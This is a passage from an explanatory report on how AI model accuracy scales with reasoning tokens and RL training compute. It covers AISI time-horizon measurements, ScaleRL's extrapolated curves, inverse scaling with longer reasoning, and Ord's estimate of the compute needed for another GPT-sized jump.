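A curve can also be steeper, so that accuracy rises more with each extra token. McFadyen and colleagues measured each curve's average slope from the point where the model passes 5 percent accuracy to the point where the curve flattens, or to the cap if it doesn't flatten. They compared the slopes with the models' release dates using Kendall's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if every newer model has a steeper curve than every older one, 0 if there is no tendency either way, and −1 if the order is reversed.

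| Benchmark | Accuracy at the cap | Tokens needed to pass 5% | Slope after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 0.94 | −0.36 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath | 0.87 | −0.33 | 0.60 |
| TerminalBench | 0.87 | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.73 | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 0.41 | −0.33 | 0.20 |
| HealthBench | 0.07 | −0.47 | −0.07 |

Newer models clearly have steeper curves on the capture-the-flag tasks. The evidence is weaker for FrontierMath and TerminalBench, because each has data for only six models. With so few, a correlation of 0.60 or stronger in either direction would arise by chance about one time in seven.

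A steeper measured slope doesn't always mean the curve has changed shape. For example, suppose an S-curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, with steepness 1 and a midpoint at 50 million tokens. With a cap of 10 million tokens, a tester sees only its lower end and measures an average slope of 20 points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the same curve moves left by a factor of 10, the tester also sees its steep middle and measures 39 points. Some of the steepening on the cyber tasks could have arisen this way.

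McFadyen and colleagues' comparison of one long attempt with ten short ones gives more direct evidence that newer models make use of long attempts. The short attempts did much better on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath, however, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with one attempt of 10 million tokens than with ten of 1 million each, which suggests that some problems need more than 1 million tokens of continuous work. Averaged over all six models, the short attempts were slightly ahead, by 65 percent to 63. There were only 12 problems, so the three models' better results with one long attempt depend on very few of them.

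Newer models show little sign of steeper curves on benchmarks with shorter questions. Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by the half-year of their release and averaged the ten best scores in each range of token use. The curves rose from one period to the next, but their slopes showed no consistent trend, and on AIME they declined. Scores generally peaked at higher token counts in later periods, except on a test of reasoning about long documents. The results for Humanity's Last Exam match those of the AISI study, which also found higher accuracy but no trend in slope.

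These half-year curves join the scores of different models, so they have the same weakness as a training trajectory. A model that uses many tokens may score well because it is better in other ways. Choosing the ten best models also favours periods with many releases, because the best ten out of a hundred will usually score higher than the best ten out of twenty.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

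The length of the tasks helps explain why curves on agent benchmarks keep rising. AISI took 211 software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, and 78 of its own cyber tasks. For each task, it compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tokens grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens.

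The scatter around the trend is wide, and AISI's own round figures don't quite fit it. They put a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and a one-hour task at millions, a faster rise than either exponent gives. The general pattern still helps explain why a curve's shape depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. If a benchmark contains tasks of very different lengths, each increase in the token budget lets the model solve some more of them, and the curve climbs steadily. If most tasks need a similar number of tokens, the curve rises quickly and then flattens.

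Newer models may use more tokens because they can complete longer tasks, without having become less efficient. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Ord notes that if agents can do tasks three times as long each year and their costs also triple, their cost relative to a person's wage stays the same.

AISI also measured each model's 80 percent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes four times out of five. On cyber tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for one recent model from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate at the current frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14. AISI concludes that the gap between models widens as the budget grows. The gap grew from under 1.5 hours to 10, but the ratio between the two horizons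 grew only from 3 to 3.5, so the extra tokens multiplied both by similar factors.

The trend across the past year's releases gives stronger evidence of a change in shape, because AISI measures it in doublings. The horizon grew about 60 percent faster when estimated at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, at 2.5 million tokens, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, and growth 60 percent faster than that would double it every 2.9 months. A small budget limits the newest models most, because they could finish the longest tasks if they had enough tokens.

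Newer models may have gained this extra range only because developers trained them on longer tasks. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 benefited from extra thinking only up to the lengths used in their training. He thinks labs learned to get gains beyond those lengths only within the past year, and perhaps only in some fields. AISI's curves can't show whether longer training tasks explain the extra range, because outsiders don't know how many tokens the models used per task in training.

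A higher average curve also doesn't mean a newer model is better at every task. AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the benchmark. Some of these reversals may be noise. If two models each attempt a task five times, with a 50 percent chance of solving it on each attempt, there is about a 38 percent chance that the newer one will solve it fewer times.

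## How far can the curves be extrapolated?

Published curves stop at the longest answers and largest training runs that have been tested. Researchers have predicted the performance of RL runs fairly well at two to three times the compute used to fit the curve. Estimates of a curve's ceiling, or of the effect of a thousandfold increase in compute, are much less reliable.

Suppose accuracy rises from 20 to 80 percent over two tenfold increases in tokens, as it did for o1 according to Ord's reading of OpenAI's chart. A straight line through those points predicts 110 percent after a third tenfold increase, which is impossible. An S-curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent predicts 94 percent. If the ceiling is 85 percent, an S-curve through the same two points predicts 84 percent.

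### Why the middle of a curve doesn't reveal its ceiling

A third measurement halfway between those two points would help distinguish the two curves, because the one with the higher ceiling passes through 50 percent there and the other through 59 percent. But most data cover less of the rise in accuracy. The next table shows three curves that all rise from 30 to 50 percent over a tenfold increase in tokens.

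| | Start | Halfway | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 30% | 40.0% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| S-curve, ceiling 100% | 30% | 39.6% | 50% | 70% | 84% |
| S-curve, ceiling 70% | 30% | 40.5% | 50% | 63% | 68% |

The three curves differ by less than 1 point where accuracy is between 30 and 50 percent, so a benchmark with a 2-point margin of error can't distinguish them in that range. At 1,000 times the starting number of tokens, they differ by up to 22 points. Only the bend in a curve indicates its ceiling, and an S-curve hardly bends near the middle. Measuring at higher token counts helps much more than adding measurements in the same range, where halving the random error takes four times as many.

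### ScaleRL's forecast to 100,000 GPU-hours

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tested extrapolation on RL compute. In work done largely at Meta, they spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) comparing ways to train models on mathematics problems. They combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and described each run with the formula

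$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

This is the S-curve from earlier, with RL compute $C$ in place of tokens. The floor $R_0$ is the pass rate before RL, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the midpoint, and $B$ again sets the steepness. The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data.

Khatri and colleagues set aside 1,000 problems from the training dataset and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the training problems, out of the fit. During that period, the pass rate rises quickly and almost linearly before it starts to follow the S-curve. In their most stable runs, including the early data made little difference.

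The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the data up to 50,000 GPU-hours, with a ceiling of 64.5 percent, closely matched the later measurements. Across three repeats of a smaller run, the estimated ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so differences of less than 2 points are treated as noise.

The forecast was easier than the doubling of compute suggests. With the fitted values of 10,909 GPU-hours for $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 1.70 for $B$, the model had already made 93 percent of its eventual gain at 50,000 GPU-hours and should have made 98 percent at 100,000. Even from a starting pass rate of zero, the second half of the run could have added only about 3 points, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close.

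The S-curve clearly predicted better than a straight line. A line drawn through the midpoint and the 50,000-hour mark would have predicted about four times as much further gain. Khatri and colleagues also made a harder forecast with a larger model, Llama-4 Scout. They fitted the curve to data up to 16,000 GPU-hours and followed the run to 45,000. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 90 percent of its gain when the forecast began.

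The choice of formula matters more when the data stop early. Researchers who study pre-training usually fit a power law, $R_C = A - D/C^B$, where $D$ is a constant. The power law gave a ceiling of 100 percent when fitted to the long run between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74 percent when the fit excluded data below 5,000 hours. The S-curve gave 64.5 percent both times. The two formulas become almost identical far above the midpoint. Khatri and colleagues got the right ceiling from the power law when they fitted it only to late data, but by then there was little left to forecast.

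A smooth formula can't predict that a training run will break down. The recipe Khatri and colleagues started from became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of answers were hitting the length limit, and their version of DeepSeek's GRPO recipe became unstable after about 6,000. The good forecasts are for recipes that stayed stable, and a developer can't be sure in advance that a recipe will. A rising share of cut-off answers is a useful warning of instability.

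### Why early leaders can finish lower

The ceiling in these fits depends on the training recipe as well as the model. In one early comparison, Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 percent just by computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision. The software that generates answers and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduces that mismatch. In the finished ScaleRL recipe, removing the extra precision hardly affected the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model. The gains from separate improvements to a recipe can therefore overlap, so they can't simply be added together.

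Some choices, such as a larger batch size (the amount of data the model learns from in each update), raise the ceiling but slow early progress. Raising the batch size from 768 to 2,048 lifted the fitted ceiling from 61.0 to 64.5 percent but more than quadrupled the compute needed to reach the midpoint. A developer who compared the two settings in short runs would have chosen the smaller batch.

The same thing happened when Khatri and colleagues let the model write longer answers during training. They compared their usual limit of about 14,000 tokens (12,000 for thinking and 2,000 for the solution) with a limit of about 32,000.

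| | Limit of 14,000 tokens | Limit of 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted ceiling | 61.0% | 64.5% |
| GPU-hours to the midpoint | 2,542 | 11,272 |
| Steepness $B$ | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| Pass rate at 5,000 GPU-hours | 54% | 36% |
| Pass rate at 20,000 GPU-hours | 60% | 56% |
| Pass rate at 100,000 GPU-hours | 61% | 64% |

The last three rows are calculated from the fitted values, assuming both runs start at a pass rate of 30 percent. On that assumption, the run with the longer limit is 18 points behind at 5,000 GPU-hours, catches up at about 35,000, and eventually leads by 3.5 points.

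The higher ceiling doesn't show how much better the model became at a fixed response length. If Khatri and colleagues also applied the training limit during testing, the model trained with 32,000 tokens could think longer in the test. Some of the 3.5 points would then come from moving along its accuracy-versus-token curve. ByteDance's run also kept improving under a higher length limit. A ceiling fitted to RL compute holds only for the length limit used in that run.

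### Forecasts on problems of another kind

ScaleRL's forecasts concern new problems from the same collection as the training problems, but developers care more about other tasks. In the runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising. Khatri and colleagues found that benchmark scores and the held-out pass rate generally rise together, and the long run also improved steadily on the 2024 AIME. But they don't settle how well a model's gains carry over to other test sets.

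In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) forecast scores on outside benchmarks directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base in two RL runs, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They used the scores up to step 200 to fit ScaleRL's S-curve (which they call log-sigmoid) and a straight line against the logarithm of compute (log-linear). They continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

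Up to step 200, the two formulas were often almost indistinguishable. After that, the line predicted the mathematics run better. For the run that included programming, the S-curve was more accurate on MATH-500, AIME, ACPBench (a planning test) and the average score. The line increasingly overestimated that run's performance as compute grew.

The table compares what the formulas imply for the mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the score at step 200 plus the line's predicted gain from doubling compute.

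| Training data and benchmark | Score at step 200 | Ceiling of the S-curve | Line at twice the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | 87.4% | 100% | 89.3% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 33.1% | 36.1% | 37.0% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 25.2% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| With programming, MATH-500 | 88.3% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| With programming, AIME 2024 | 46.2% | 46.6% | 52.8% |
| With programming, AIME 2025 | 31.4% | 35.8% | 34.7% |

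Only the fifth row is a strong test, since the line's prediction there is 6 points above the S-curve's maximum. In the other rows, the two formulas predict nearly the same score after a doubling of compute. Each AIME score comes from 32 answers to each of 30 questions, which leaves random variation of up to about 1.5 points. The line may therefore have predicted the mathematics run well only because the run hadn't yet begun to level off.

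Forecasts were less reliable on programming and planning than on mathematics, and individual benchmarks were less predictable than their average. The average can look smooth even when one benchmark rises faster than expected and another falls.

The fitted ceilings were the weakest part of the analysis. For the mathematics run, the ceiling on LiveCodeBench was 100 percent, the highest value the fitting procedure allowed, though the model scored 35.3 percent at step 200. In the same fit, the halfway point came at more than a million GPU-hours. For the other run, the same LiveCodeBench scores gave a ceiling of 48.5 percent when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they counted training steps. They warn that such values don't establish long-run ceilings.

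They also derive both formulas from a simplified model in which RL shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work. Over a limited stretch of training, each formula stays within a few percentage points of that model's true path, so a good fit over such a stretch is weak evidence for either formula and even weaker evidence for its predictions far outside the data.

### The short end of a token curve

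Extrapolating a curve to the left estimates how a model would do with very little thinking. The line in the opening example falls to −10 percent at a tenth of the tokens used at its first point. A real curve flattens at a floor instead, because guessing alone gives 25 percent on a multiple-choice test with four options, and a model can answer some questions with no written working.

Accuracy can be very high even at the low-token end of the curve. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gave models trivial counting questions surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. All the models scored close to 100 percent with little or no reasoning. A line fitted to long answers would be no use for estimating accuracy on such short ones.

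The floor also changes from one generation of models to the next. Epoch AI notes that what models can work out in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token, seems to be growing exponentially. Some problems that once took a long chain of thought may therefore need only a short one. Epoch AI doesn't think RL is the main cause, and adds that the trend may depend on larger models, which cost more per token. An older model's curve is thus a poor predictor of a newer model's accuracy at low token counts.

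Short answers cost little to generate, so testers can measure the low-token end of the curve and have no good reason to extrapolate it. They should measure it both by asking for brief answers and by cutting long ones short.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

At high token counts, a curve may keep rising, level off or turn down. An S-curve can represent the first two but not the third. Gema and colleagues looked for tasks where accuracy falls as a model reasons for longer, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

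In the counting task, Gema and colleagues told models that someone has, for example, an apple and an orange, added irrelevant Python code or statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. They varied the length of reasoning in two ways. In the controlled version, they asked for different amounts of thinking. In the natural version, they set no budget, drew five answers to each question and sorted them by length.

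In the controlled version, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 percent to between 85 and 90 percent as it reasoned longer about questions with mathematical distractions, and to about 80 percent when the distractions were Python code. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable with mathematical distractions and improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code. Where the researchers could read the reasoning, they found that models tried to use every piece of information in the prompt. Some considered the simple answer and then returned to the distractions.

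Accuracy fell most steeply when the models chose how long to reason. With five distractions, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 70 percent among its shortest answers and 30 percent among its longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way when the researchers set the budget. In the online discussion of *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, a reader objected that sorting answers by length controls for the difficulty of the question but not for whether the model got stuck on that attempt. A stuck model writes more and is more often wrong, even if the extra writing doesn't cause the errors.

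This is a serious objection to the natural results, as it was to the similar ones in *Re²*. The controlled results largely avoid it because the researchers chose the budget, though the models followed that budget only loosely. There is therefore good evidence that longer thinking itself lowers accuracy for Claude Opus 4 on these counting questions, but much weaker evidence for R1.

Other tasks gave mixed results. Gema and colleagues asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. With no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on hours of study, the best predictor in the data. With more reasoning, it gave more weight to sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it 8 or 16 examples of students with their real grades largely corrected this.

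On logic puzzles with up to eight rows and columns, Claude Opus 4's accuracy first rose with the thinking budget, then fell, then recovered, so extrapolating from either the first rise or the fall would have predicted the wrong direction. Solving even the largest puzzle without wrong turns takes only about 6,400 tokens, well within the 16,000-token limit, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the fall.

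Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to produce failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. The models they tested also date from mid-2025 or earlier, and newer ones may better resist the distractions in these tasks.

*Lost in the Noise* (2026) suggests that the prompt can determine whether accuracy rises or falls with length. It used the natural method on four benchmarks. With clean prompts, accuracy fell with length on BBQ, a test of social bias, and BBEH-Mini, a set of hard reasoning problems. It rose on MuSiQue, where a question takes several steps of lookup, and on a simulated retail help desk. When the researchers added misleading text, accuracy fell with length on all four benchmarks for every model they tested. The misleading text also made the answers longer. The objection about stuck attempts applies here too, but it doesn't easily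 explain why the trend reversed on two of the benchmarks.

Training can also change whether accuracy rises or falls with longer reasoning. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. Before RL, accuracy collapsed as the model reasoned for longer, and ordinary RL left it erratic. After the researchers also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 77.1 percent. That peak came at only 35 to 40 tokens, so the result may not carry over to models that reason for thousands of tokens.

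Some testing methods can't detect a decline. The UK AI Security Institute's cumulative solve curves, for example, can level off but never fall. To find out whether longer thinking makes the final answer worse, a tester has to score the final answer at each budget.

### Would another GPT-sized jump take a million times more RL?

In the boldest extrapolation in this debate, Ord estimated in November 2025 that RL would need about a million times more compute to match the gain from one generation of GPT models to the next, and concluded that this is infeasible. He calls the estimate, which combines several rough figures, an educated guess.

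| Step | Ord's figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT generation through pre-training | 100 times the compute | Approximate history from GPT-1 to GPT-4 |
| The same gain through longer thinking | 1,000 times the thinking | Two estimates from 2021 and 2023 |
| The same gain through RL | 1,000,000 times the RL | His exchange rate from OpenAI's charts |
| Total training cost | 1,000,000 times the cost | Assumes RL already costs about as much as pre-training |

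The first step describes the past, though nobody has defined a "GPT-sized jump" as a number of points on a benchmark. The second step is an extrapolation from older systems. Ord takes it from Jones (2021), which is about board games, and Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), both published before o1 came out. It is unknown whether the same ratio holds for models trained to reason at length.

The third step applies the exchange rate far outside the range where it was measured. Ord measured the rate over a 10,000-fold range of RL compute that ended with o3. He estimates that developers had scaled RL up about a millionfold by late 2025, so the next millionfold increase would end at roughly 100 million times o3's RL compute. AIME scores can't show a trend over that range. At 15.5 points per tenfold increase, a millionfold increase would add 93 points, but even the weakest checkpoint on OpenAI's chart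 was only 74 points short of a perfect score. The forecast therefore depends on the exchange rate between RL and thinking staying the same across a series of harder tests.

Small changes to the inputs also change the estimate a lot. With Ord's rounded slopes, the increase in RL is the square of the increase in thinking. If the second step were 300 times instead of 1,000, the estimate would be 90,000 times, and if it were 3,000, the estimate would be 9 million. The unrounded slopes from OpenAI's training charts give 285,000 or 640,000. If better methods have doubled the slope for RL, as Epoch AI thinks possible, the estimate falls to about 1,000.

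ScaleRL's results suggest that RL on a fixed model with a fixed recipe approaches a ceiling, in which case even a million times more compute may not be enough. According to the curve fitted to the 100,000-hour run, continuing the run indefinitely would add only about 2 percent of the total gain. But developers don't keep the model and recipe fixed. Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling with a larger model, a longer thinking limit and a larger batch. Epoch AI adds that much of the effort since o3 has gone into applying RL to fields beyond mathematics and programming. Ord's figure is best read as the compute needed for progress if only the amount of RL changes.

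In July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had spent as much compute on RL as on pre-training for its Grok 4 model. From that starting point, ten times more RL multiplies the total training compute by 5.5. A million times more multiplies it by about 500,000, which is half of Ord's round figure, though the difference hardly matters. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 processors, and Ord calculates that a millionfold increase would mean replacing each processor with five data centres of the same size. The training would then use five years of the world's electricity.

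Ord's nearer forecast requires much less extrapolation. He expected developers could increase RL by another 10 or 100 times and get one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5, after which RL would stop being cheap. At his exchange rate, those increases are equivalent to about 3 and 10 times as much thinking. Even if the rate is wrong by a factor of several, his point about cost holds, because RL was almost free only while it was a small share of the total training cost.
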